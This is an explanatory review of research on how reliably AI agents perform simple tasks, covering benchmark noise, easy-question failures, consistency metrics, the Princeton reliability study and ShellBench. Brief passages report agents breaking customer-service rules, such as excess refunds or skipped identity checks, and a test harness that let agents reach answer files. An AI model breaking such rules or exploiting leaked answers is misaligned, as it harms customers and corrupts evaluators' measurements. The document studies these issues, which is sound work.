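Chance can also hide a real relationship. OpenClaw's *ClawBench* (2026), a different benchmark from ClawsBench, tested eight models three times on each of 40 tasks to measure how much scores vary by chance. It separated the variance between repeated runs of the same model, which is noise, from the variance between the models' averages, which it treats as capability. Capability made up 52.7% of the total and noise 47.3%. On 21 of the 40 tasks, there was at least as much noise as capability, so ranking the models on a single run of one of those tasks would be close to random.

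Noise weakens a correlation because it adds to the spread of the scores without adding anything that the two scores share. If one score is free of noise, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of variance that is capability)

If a perfectly measured score on a hard benchmark had a true correlation of 0.8 with ability at a chore, its correlation with single runs of the chore would be 0.8 × √0.527, or about 0.58. A researcher would conclude that the benchmark explains a third of the differences between models (0.58²), when it really explains almost two thirds (0.8²). Capability probably accounts for somewhat less than 52.7% of the variance in single runs, because a model's average over three runs still contains a third of the noise variance. Removing that noise lowers 0.58 to about 0.53.

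These figures apply to one run of one task. Published averages are less noisy because much of the noise cancels out over many tasks. But someone who asks an agent to sort an inbox gets a single run, which depends partly on luck, so a correlation corrected for noise would overstate how well a benchmark score predicts the result of that run.

OpenClaw responded by publishing a smaller set of 19 tasks that separate the models better. The tasks it left out include nine on which every leading model scored above 0.85. Dropping these makes sense for ranking models, but they are the kind of task a buyer would use to look for occasional failures at easy work.

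### General scores and simple tasks

No study appears to correlate general capability scores with failure rates on simple tasks across many current models. The closest studies compare general benchmarks with tests of particular skills, and their results depend on how similar the skills are. *AgentVQA* (2026) tests the visual understanding that agents need. Its ranking of models had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Results on its spatial planning questions had a correlation of 0.90 with results on a test in which models act in a simulated physical world. The science ranking came from only 150 questions, so noise may account for part of the difference.

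Haznitrama and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They adapted three psychological tests for ten models, most of them from 2025, and compared each model's average on those tests with its average on eleven standard benchmarks. The correlation was 0.86, but with only ten models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97. The psychological tests also mix easy and difficult material. People solved only 44% of the puzzles in the text version of one test, but 81% in the picture version. The models' scores on the picture version were almost unrelated to their benchmark averages, with a correlation of 0.09. GPT-5 solved 28% of the picture puzzles, while the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-235B solved 49%.

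Another test is both simple and feedback-dependent. A token is hidden in one of eight boxes, which the player opens one at a time. Each time the player finds the token, it moves to a box that has not held it before, and the game continues until every box has held it. The score is the share of tokens found, reduced for pointless moves such as reopening a box just seen to be empty. People who could see a list of their earlier moves, as the models always could, scored 0.99 when the boxes were shown as a picture. Nine of the ten models scored a perfect 1.00 when the game was in text. With pictures, Gemini 3 Pro still scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored 0.93, but six models scored below 0.05.

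On a harder picture version with twelve boxes and two tokens, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.79 and GPT-5 scored 0.63, while people scored 0.96. The two models were still the best of the ten, as a general factor would predict, but they made avoidable mistakes in a game that people play almost perfectly.

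## Easy questions that strong models still get wrong

A wrong answer to a single question is easier to interpret than a failed chore or a lost game, because the model has no tools to misuse and no earlier mistakes to recover from. If models learned the way people mostly do, they would stop getting easy questions wrong before they mastered hard ones.

### Larger models and easy questions, 2020 to 2023

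*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested that expectation on 32 models from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and the openly developed BLOOM family. The models dated from 2020 to 2023 and included GPT-4. Some were trained only to predict text, and others were also trained to follow instructions, often with human feedback.

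The researchers tested the models on five kinds of task. For each kind, they looked for a property that makes an item harder, such as the number of letters in an anagram. They then used a survey of people's expectations to convert that property into a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of average people expected to fail the item.

| Task | Measure of difficulty | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
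| Addition | Number of carries | 24,427 + 7,120 | 35 |
| Anagram | Number of letters | "efe" (fee) | 18 |
| Geography | How little known the city is | Largest city within 27 km of Toronto | 92 |
| Science | People's ratings of the question | What light does when it shines through a diamond | 37 |
| Rearranging information | Amount of text and of change | Extract the domain from an email address | 39 |

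All the models got fewer items right as the items became harder for people, but almost no difficulty level was easy enough for any of them to be reliable. The exception was easy science questions, which GPT-4 answered almost perfectly. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on items of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy, even on the easiest items.

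The kind of failure also changed. Early models often avoided the question, for instance by producing text that didn't answer it. Larger models with more training in following instructions avoided questions less and gave plausible wrong answers more often, which can be harder for users to notice than non-answers. In a second study, people who checked the models' answers often overlooked errors on difficult questions, and there was no range of easy questions where they reliably caught the mistakes.

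The paper's title is therefore easy to misread. The later models were "less reliable" in that wrong answers replaced non-answers and their success matched human difficulty less closely. But they gave more correct answers, and rewording a question changed their results less. Some of the easy items were not simple, since people expected a third of adults to fail at an addition with one carry. All these models are now obsolete.

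### Famous puzzles made trivial

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Google DeepMind researchers Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 well-known puzzles that models could answer and changed a few words or numbers in each to make the answer obvious. They called the altered versions "unpuzzles".

In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

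1. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2.
2. The difference between any two counts therefore either stays the same or changes by 3.
3. If all the chameleons are one colour, the other two counts are both zero, so their difference is zero.
4. Two of the starting counts must therefore differ by a multiple of 3. The actual differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no.

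The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can now meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all the chameleons are maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it never mentioned this simple pairing. Instead, it adapted the original proof, which can show that an outcome is impossible but not that it is reachable.

Often the final answer was wrong too. All ten models that the researchers tested did worse on the easy versions, including these five:

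| Model | Original puzzles | Unpuzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

To test whether the models were recalling famous solutions, the researchers rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with the same logic in a new setting. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams. Every model they tested on these versions did better than on the familiar wording. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 33% to 52% and o3's from 75% to 80%. Recall explains part of the failure, but o3 still missed a fifth of the reworded questions.

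The ten models' scores on the hard and easy versions have a correlation of 0.74, so someone who chose a model by its results on the hard puzzles would have picked a fairly good one for the easy puzzles. But they would have been wrong to expect it to score higher on the easy puzzles than on the hard ones, even though the questions differed by only a few words or numbers.

Malek and colleagues also generated tasks that are tedious rather than difficult, such as counting how often several words appear in a passage. o1 was nearly perfect on short passages but fell below 40% on much longer ones. Small error rates can produce this result. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step would complete a 100-step task correctly only 37% of the time. People also lose count, so the longest versions may not be simple for them.

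### Repeated and random mistakes

A model that recalls a famous solution will probably make the same mistake whenever someone asks the question, while other mistakes come and go. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two kinds by putting each question to a model at least 30 times. The study, which came partly from Anthropic, divides error as follows:

error = bias² + variance

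Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when all of the error comes from variance.

If a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong with probability q, its total squared error is 2q, made up of 2q² in squared bias and 2q(1 − q) in variance. Its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is therefore 1 − q. Of the two imaginary agents, agent A always fails the same 10% of tasks and has an incoherence of 0, while agent B fails at random 10% of the time and has an incoherence of 0.9. The study's main results use a different measure of error, but squared error gave similar results.

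The researchers also tested the effect of model size by running Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used how long the largest model reasoned about each question as a stand-in for its difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors at every difficulty level and improved fastest on the hardest questions. As the models grew, their remaining errors on easy questions became more coherent. Incoherence on the hardest questions stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy.

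This is more encouraging than the results of Zhou and colleagues, because errors on easy questions did fall with size. But the remaining mistakes are "more coherent", meaning that a larger share of them repeat, and this changes which remedies work. If a model answers a yes-or-no question wrong at random 10% of the time, taking the majority of three answers reduces the error rate to 2.8%, but voting doesn't help if the model always gets the question wrong. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini on science questions, where averaging over more answers reduced the variance but did not change the bias.

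In this study, easy questions were those a model dealt with quickly, which may not be the ones people find easy. An unpuzzle could count as hard by this measure because models tend to overthink it.

### Models' own sense of difficulty

Mistakes on easy questions would matter less if models were less confident in their wrong answers. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. In separate conversations, the models rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. They also attempted versions with an added passage that looked relevant but did not change the answer.

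| Model's own rating | Correct, original problem | Correct, with irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% |

The models' ratings identified the problems they were most likely to fail but were otherwise of little use. The correlation between rating and accuracy was only −0.185. If a firm gave people the problems that the models rated 7.6 or higher, people would handle about 17% of the work, and the models' accuracy would rise only from 60% on all problems to about 65% on the remaining ones.

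The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by almost 18 percentage points on the problems the models rated easiest and by 6 on those they rated hardest. Part of this difference is an artefact, because many of the problems rated hardest were ones that the model in question had never solved, so its score on them couldn't fall. When Akimitsu left out every problem that a model solved less than half the time, the trend was half as steep and no longer statistically significant. The average loss of 12 points is better supported. Models that reason before answering had no clear advantage, and the models did not rate the misleading versions as harder.

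These problems are difficult by human standards, and are called easy here only because the models rated them that way. The experiment therefore can't show how often models fail at simple tasks, but it gives a reason not to rely on the models' ratings to decide which tasks are safe.

### The newest models

The best models have nearly caught up with people on SimpleBench, a well-known test of everyday reasoning about space, time and social situations that includes trick questions. It has 213 questions with six options each, and models answer each question five times, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. SimpleBench's own page, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, listed GPT-4o at 17.8%, barely better than guessing, and Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4% in November 2025. People averaged 83.7%.

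The page's title is out of date. By 8 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra 83.6%, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026). The human figure comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each and could easily be off by five points in either direction, so the models and the people are about level. But the people missed one question in six, so many of the questions aren't simple tasks. A model can therefore match people on SimpleBench and still fail at things that nearly every adult gets right.

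Models do much worse on trick questions written to defeat them. The best known is whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. According to *BrainBench* (2026), most of the 53 models that Opper AI tested on a version of this question recommended walking. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues created 1,145 similar questions, each of which hides an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among numbers that make the question look like a calculation problem. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, both pointed out the impossibility and declined to go along with it in only 54.8% of cases.

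Wu and colleagues rewrote their questions until a strong model failed them and kept those that worked best, so this figure is not an estimate of how often Opus fails at everyday questions. The scoring was also strict, because a model did not pass if it noticed the problem but still did the calculation. Opus missed the problem entirely in 31.1% of cases, while GLM-5.1 noticed it but did the calculation anyway in 44.0%. When the researchers later asked some of the models about the same facts without the distracting task, the models often knew them, so the failures came largely from not applying knowledge. A short added instruction prevented many of these failures.

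The surrounding instructions can matter more than the question. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 attempts when given only a set of instructions for reasoning in steps. When the same instructions were placed inside two longer prompts of the kind that commercial products use, it succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts with one and 6 of 20 with the other. Trying the question in a bare chat window would therefore have told a buyer little about how the model behaves inside a product.

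### Errors in the answer key

Some apparent failures are caused by errors in the benchmark. One arithmetic question describes 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the official answer was 2. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) searched for such errors in samples from 15 older benchmarks. They gave every question to several models and inspected by hand those where at least one model's answer differed from the official one. When they found an error, they corrected the answer or discarded the question.

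The share of errors due to faulty questions varied widely between benchmarks. It was 77% on SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, and 48% on GSM8K, which covers grade-school mathematics, but only 10% on a test of what pronouns refer to and 5% on high-school mathematics. A model that scores 95% on a benchmark could therefore have a real failure rate of little more than 1% or almost 5%, depending on the quality of the questions. The shares of errors are averages over models available in January 2025. Faulty questions will account for more of a better model's apparent failures, because it makes fewer real mistakes on the same benchmark.

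Real mistakes remained after the cleaning. Most of the models misread a sentence in which someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it got full of ink", taking "it" to mean the pen instead of the coffee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that 4,422 students would fill exactly 737 six-seat buses, then rounded up to 738. More capable models generally made fewer errors, but even o1, the best overall, missed 2 of 274 grade-school problems and 5 of 195 pronoun questions.

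Newer models may well answer all of these questions correctly, but they could still make mistakes at work. A model with failure rate f gets n questions right in a row with probability (1 − f)^n, which falls below 5% only when f is greater than about 3/n. The largest cleaned set has 274 questions, so a perfect score on it is compatible with a failure rate of 1.1%.

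## Princeton's comparison of accuracy and reliability in 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured reliability separately from accuracy in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Reliability includes things a failure rate doesn't show, such as whether a request that worked today will work again tomorrow and whether the agent will notice when it has gone wrong. Between March 2024, when the oldest model came out, and May 2026, when the newest did, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only a little.

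The study measures accuracy and reliability on the same tasks, so it shows whether models that succeed more often at a given kind of work also become more consistent at it. If they do, a buyer can treat a rising success rate as a sign of reliability. Otherwise, the buyer has to measure both. The study can't show whether a score in research mathematics predicts failures at simple tasks.

### Four dimensions of reliability

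Flight software and reactor controls have to do more than work well on average. The US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues compared the standards of several safety-critical industries and found four recurring concerns, which they turned into twelve metrics for agents. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

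| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded requests |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
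| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

The most useful of these measures for someone delegating simple work are outcome consistency, robustness to rewording, and discrimination. The order of an agent's actions matters to an auditor, but not to a customer who gets the right refund.

The robustness metrics divide accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy. An agent that solves 80% of tasks as originally worded and 60% after rewording scores 0.75. The score can't exceed 1, even if the agent does better under the changed conditions.

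An agent that reports 80% confidence after every task and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it failed. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, and guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0.

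### Scoring outcome consistency

Outcome consistency is the average of an agent's scores over all tasks. The agent's score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed.

The imaginary agents A and B from the opening section both succeed in 90% of attempts, but their consistency differs:

- Agent A always solves 90 tasks (p = 1) and never solves the other ten (p = 0). Both (2 × 1 − 1)² and (2 × 0 − 1)² equal 1, so its average is 1.0.
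- Agent B has a 90% chance at every task, so each one scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.8² = 0.64, and so does the average.

Researchers can't observe p directly, so they estimate it from the share of successes in a few runs. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five agree, 0.36 if four agree, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Agent B would succeed five times in a row on 59% of tasks by chance, and its average score would be about 0.71 instead of 0.64. Using k runs inflates a task's expected score by 4p(1 − p)/k, so a test with few runs makes an inconsistent agent look more consistent than it is.

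An earlier version of the paper contained a mistake that made scores too low. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the original calculation overestimated the variation between runs, so every task with mixed results scored 0. Four successes in five counted the same as three in five, and agent B would have averaged 0.59. Four readers independently reported the error. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on the earlier version, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. The tracker's corrected scores, which include some newer models, run from 0.55 to 0.87.

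High consistency isn't always a good sign, because an agent that fails every task also scores 1. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, one of the two sets of tasks in the study, outcome consistency is 0.84 for both the most accurate agent (79.2%) and the least accurate (12.9%), which mostly fails the same tasks repeatedly.

### The tests

The researchers used 165 questions from GAIA, which take web browsing, reading files and some reasoning to answer. People usually get more than 90% right, so many of the questions are simple or nearly so, although some require many steps.

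The study used the airline part of τ-bench, in which the agent handles customer service for an airline and another model plays the customer. The agent succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state, for instance with the right flight booked. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised calibration scores in particular, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

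The protocol had five parts:

1. The agent attempts each task five times under identical conditions.
2. It attempts five rewordings of each task, which GPT-4o wrote in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.
3. It repeats the tasks while some of its tools fail, for example by timing out or returning a server error.
4. It repeats them with changed data formats, so that a departure at "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM".
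5. After finishing a task, it rates its confidence in the result from 0 to 100.

GPT-4o also read the records of each run and looked for broken rules, such as refunding too much or skipping an identity check.

The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where the model allowed it. Results still varied because of effects such as tiny rounding differences on busy servers. Agents in ordinary use may run at a higher temperature and could be less consistent than in this study.

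The fault test was milder than its rate of one simulated fault in every five tool calls suggests. In the published outline of the code, the testing software retries each faulty call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so about 2% of calls returned an error to the agent. An agent that made 20 calls per task would have received at least one error in roughly a third of its tasks.

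Rewording could also make a question easier. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, while a published rewording asks about Paris directly, which saves the agent a step. Changes like this can hide some of the harm that rewording does to performance.

### Results over two years

Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents can behave consistently more easily on τ-bench's airline tasks because they choose from a short list of tools and the database changes only when they act. On the open web, a slightly different first search can lead to a completely different series of pages.

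Outcome consistency was among the weakest results, and it did not improve dependably from one generation to the next. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers attribute this to larger models knowing more ways of solving a problem and therefore varying more. Part of the pattern may also arise because a model that can't do a task fails it every time, which counts as perfect consistency, while a better model that sometimes succeeds gets mixed results. An agent with 12.9% accuracy can't have a true consistency below 0.55, even if its few successes are completely random. A small model's high consistency score is therefore a reason to prefer it only if its accuracy is also high.

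Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but take them in a different order. The amount of computing they used on a question also varied between runs, especially on GAIA.

Calibration improved clearly, with Anthropic's Claude models doing best. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. These models' confidence roughly matched how often they succeeded overall, but it did not reliably distinguish their successes from their failures. A firm that wants to save work by having people check only the doubtful results needs good discrimination more than good calibration.

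On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for coping with tool faults, though this is less impressive given how few errors reached them. Rewording caused more trouble. Scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00 with a median of 0.82, so the typical agent lost nearly a fifth of its successes when the same question was reworded. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little from rewording.

GAIA has three difficulty levels, based on how many steps a question takes. Some models became less consistent from the first level to the third, but others were more consistent on the hardest questions, probably because they failed them every time. Sensitivity to faults and changed formats had no clear relationship with difficulty. An agent that breaks when a website changes its date format may therefore be as likely to break on an easy question as on a hard one.

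Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind.

### GPT-5.5 in detail

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, ranked sixth of the 15 for overall reliability. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the corresponding page for its predecessor, Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, allow a comparison on identical tasks:

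| | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 | 0.76 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.872 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Accuracy on τ-bench rose by 19 points, but outcome consistency barely changed. The figures are precise enough to show why. Although the paper describes five runs per task, they fit three: 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 attempts, and 78 is three times 26. With three runs, a consistency of 0.829 means that five of the 26 tasks had mixed results, and 0.795 means that six did. The rest can be worked out from the success rates:

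| Tasks on τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Mixed results | 6 | 5 |
| Failed every time | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |

The newer model gained mainly by solving tasks that the older one always failed. A trial would have revealed these failures, like agent A's. The number of tasks with unpredictable results fell by only one, so they make up a larger share of the tasks the newer model can still fail. Hägele and colleagues found the opposite on easy general-knowledge questions, where larger models' remaining errors were more repeatable. The τ-bench result could be due to chance because it covers only 26 tasks.

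The confidence scores also look better than they are. GPT-5.5's Brier score on τ-bench is 0.844, only slightly better than the 0.837 (1 − 0.795 × 0.205) an agent would get by reporting its average success rate of 79.5% after every task. GPT-5.5's discrimination score of 0.720 suggests its confidence is somewhat more informative than that, but the estimate depends on just 16 failed attempts.

GPT-5.5 did worse on GAIA, whose questions most people can answer. Its consistency was 0.60, which means that two attempts at the same question would end differently at least about a quarter of the time.

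### Weights, benchmarks and harnesses

The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency is itself an average of outcomes, actions and resources, so the chance of getting the same result twice determines only a ninth of the total. If GPT-5.5 became perfectly consistent in its GAIA results and nothing else changed, its overall score would rise from 0.79 to about 0.83. Robustness makes up a third of the score and is already near its ceiling for most agents. Some of the slow progress in overall reliability therefore comes from how the researchers built the score.

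The predictability third of the score has the opposite effect because it is the Brier score, which rises with accuracy even if an agent gets no better at judging when it is right. An agent that always reports 90% confidence scores 0.43 when it succeeds at 30% of tasks and 0.83 when it succeeds at 80%. This metric therefore depends on accuracy, although the paper describes its metrics as independent of it.

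Across the 15 agents on the tracker, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of 0.92, but ten additional points of accuracy go with an increase of less than 0.03 in the reliability score. Whether reliability is "lagging" depends partly on the scale, since even the worst agent scores 0.69 overall. The correlation between accuracy and outcome consistency is 0.43, which could be due to chance with only 15 agents. Results for separate metrics, such as GPT-5.5's five unpredictable tasks, are easier to interpret than the overall score.

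Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the total, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would have a good average. They also encourage users to choose their own weights, since consistency isn't always useful. A writing assistant, for example, shouldn't suggest the same plot every time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses no total. It keeps each metric separate and sets a minimum for each before testing begins. This makes sense for a bank, since good calibration can't make up for payments that succeed only on some days.

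The two benchmarks cover little of the work agents do, and the 26 airline tasks are a small sample of customer service. If those tasks were drawn at random from all such requests, GPT-5.5's 79.5% would have a margin of error of about 15 points. Repeating each task more often would not reduce the margin much, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the sample. A single reliability figure combines this uncertainty with differences between tasks and variation between runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes separating the three.

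The study also used only one harness for each benchmark. Before the final version, the researchers found three ways their GAIA harness could expose the answers. The agent could open a folder containing the answer file, see other folder names that revealed which benchmark it was taking, and reach websites with copies of the answers. The harness also had faults that hurt the agents, including a missing component that made every task with an Excel file fail. The team fixed all of these problems.

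### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would need no separate measure of reliability, since an agent that never fails is automatically consistent and can truthfully claim full confidence every time. But they argue that raising accuracy is not enough for current agents, which are far from perfect. At any lower accuracy, two agents can still differ in reliability, as agents A and B do.

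The consistency formula shows how quickly this difference shrinks. For a given accuracy, consistency is lowest when the agent has the same chance of success on every task, as agent B does:

| Accuracy | Lowest possible consistency | Failures in 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 500 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 200 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 100 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 0.996 | 1 |

At 80% accuracy, an agent's consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so accuracy gives little idea of how consistent the agent is. At 99% accuracy, consistency must be at least 0.96, but the ten failures in every 1,000 jobs can still be entirely random.

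In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that agents working alone where the stakes are high would need 99.9% to 99.999% reliability for unpredictability to stop mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. They acknowledge that extending the current trend in a straight line would bring perfect reliability within three years, but they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. Little evidence supports either forecast, because their benchmarks are too small to measure failure rates of one in a thousand.

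Part of the reply is also less convincing for simple tasks. The paper argues that agents will stay well below perfect accuracy because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. But a firm that wants its invoices entered has the same task as models improve, so accuracy on that task could come close to 100% even as new benchmarks keep scores low elsewhere. The objection may therefore become correct for particular chores long before it is correct for agents in general. Until then, high accuracy on a fixed set of requests isn't sufficient evidence of reliability, because an agent can still fail when a customer phrases one differently.

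### A benchmark close to its ceiling

Agents already have very high accuracy on CORE-Bench, a test in which they receive the code and data from a published scientific study, get the code running, and answer questions about the results. This takes training, so it isn't a simple task. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a corrected version with 39 tasks. The best agent solved all 39, and the next four solved 38 each.

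The team, which includes several researchers from the 15-model study, then ran five OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 another five times each. The more accurate agents were also more consistent, both in their results and in how much text they processed. This contrasts with the weak relationship in the larger study and gives some support to the redundancy objection.

The finding gives limited support to the view that reliability follows accuracy, because it covers only five models from one company and is partly a result of arithmetic. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs on average. At that success rate, consistency can't fall below about 0.74, and each further gain in accuracy raises the minimum. The finding fits the view near the top of the accuracy scale, but it provides little evidence about agents that succeed 60% or 80% of the time.

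The agents succeeded in 93% of runs, but their average stated confidence was 32.1%, and none was better than chance at telling its successes from its failures. They were less confident when more commands had failed during a run, but failed commands were unrelated to final success. If a firm sent every result with a confidence below 50% to human reviewers, they would check a lot of correct work and be no more likely to find mistakes than if they had picked results at random.

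The harness made more difference than the choice among these models. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI, and 51.3% in one called CORE-Agent. GPT-5.1 did so much worse in a newer version of Codex CLI that Nadgir and colleagues tested it in the older version and the other four models in the newer one. Claude Opus 4.5 was 82.1% accurate in two harnesses, but on 12 of the 39 tasks it succeeded in one and failed in the other. A firm that changes its harness may therefore have to work out again which tasks are safe to delegate, even if the success rate stays the same.

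### Newer models

The Princeton tracker has no model newer than those in the paper. The team had not tested Claude Opus 4.8 when it published the final results, and the tracker doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Other researchers have repeated tasks with newer models, but without the full set of metrics.

Vrdoljak and colleagues ran Astra and Opus 5.5, the two leaders on their 100 programming tasks, five times on each task and counted how often they completed it in full:

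| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with full credit | 23.4% | 26.6% |
| Tasks with full credit in all five runs | 15 | 9 |
| Tasks with full credit in at least one run | 36 | 47 |

Opus did slightly better on single runs and completed more of the tasks at least once, but Astra had more tasks that it completed on every run. A programmer who can check several attempts would do better with Opus, while someone who needs the first attempt to be right on familiar work might prefer Astra. The tasks are hard, and neither model completes most of them, but the results show that the difference between agents A and B persists among the best current models.

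An agent can also get almost the same benchmark total on every run while succeeding at different tasks. In the same study, Claude Fable 5.1 had the least consistent scores on individual tasks but the most stable overall score, because its good and bad runs cancelled out. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar effect after repeating 50 tasks. The share of tasks whose result changed ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Sol to 46% for Anthropic's Sonnet, but every model's average score stayed almost the same. Sonnet's share was only 25% on a larger set of 87 tasks, so the figure depends on which tasks the researchers repeat.

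## Everyday office and web chores: ShellBench and similar tests

GPT-6 Astra solves 97.6% of the research problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, but it succeeds in 62.5% of attempts on ShellBench, a set of everyday chores such as choosing a restaurant or checking freight charges. Whether this gap shows that the model is unreliable at simple tasks depends on what counts as a failure on ShellBench and whether the chores are as easy as they sound.

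The OpenClaw Foundation, which maintains an open-source AI assistant, published ShellBench with several partners in November 2026. Koc and colleagues gave twelve models three attempts at each of 100 tasks, in each of five harnesses and at each of three levels of reasoning effort. They left out one model in one harness, which left 59 combinations of model and harness and 53,100 attempts.

*OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), published on launch day, counted 13 models and listed Nvidia among their developers. The paper and the foundation's announcement, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026), both name 12 models, none from Nvidia. The paper mentions Nvidia's Nemotron models only as candidates for a later study. Rubio-Licht's costs are also slightly lower than the paper's, so the article may draw on an earlier set of results.

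### Choosing a restaurant

One task asks the agent to pick a dinner spot for Zainab and three friends that evening. The agent has to write a short note with its recommendation, rule out the near-misses, and name the exact files it used "for the decisive budget/timing call". It has 180 files to search, including emails, chat logs, receipts and saved web pages. They rule out all but one restaurant:

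1. Marlowe Bistro looks open on a saved web page, but an email from that afternoon says it is closed for a private event.
2. Baan Thai has a table at 7:15, but at its more distant branch. The nearer branch can't promise food without shellfish, to which one guest is allergic.
3. Cicoria costs £38 a head plus 13.5% service, or about £43. The group usually spends £35 to £38.
4. Kesar Kitchen has confirmed a table for four, noted the guests' allergies and will take a £20 voucher.

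GPT-6.1 Sol then judges the note against nine criteria. Four concern correctness. The other five are safety rules against things like recommending a closed restaurant or quoting a private message from the files. An attempt passes only if it meets all nine.

| Result | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Met all nine criteria | 152 |
| Failed only to name the required files | 331 |
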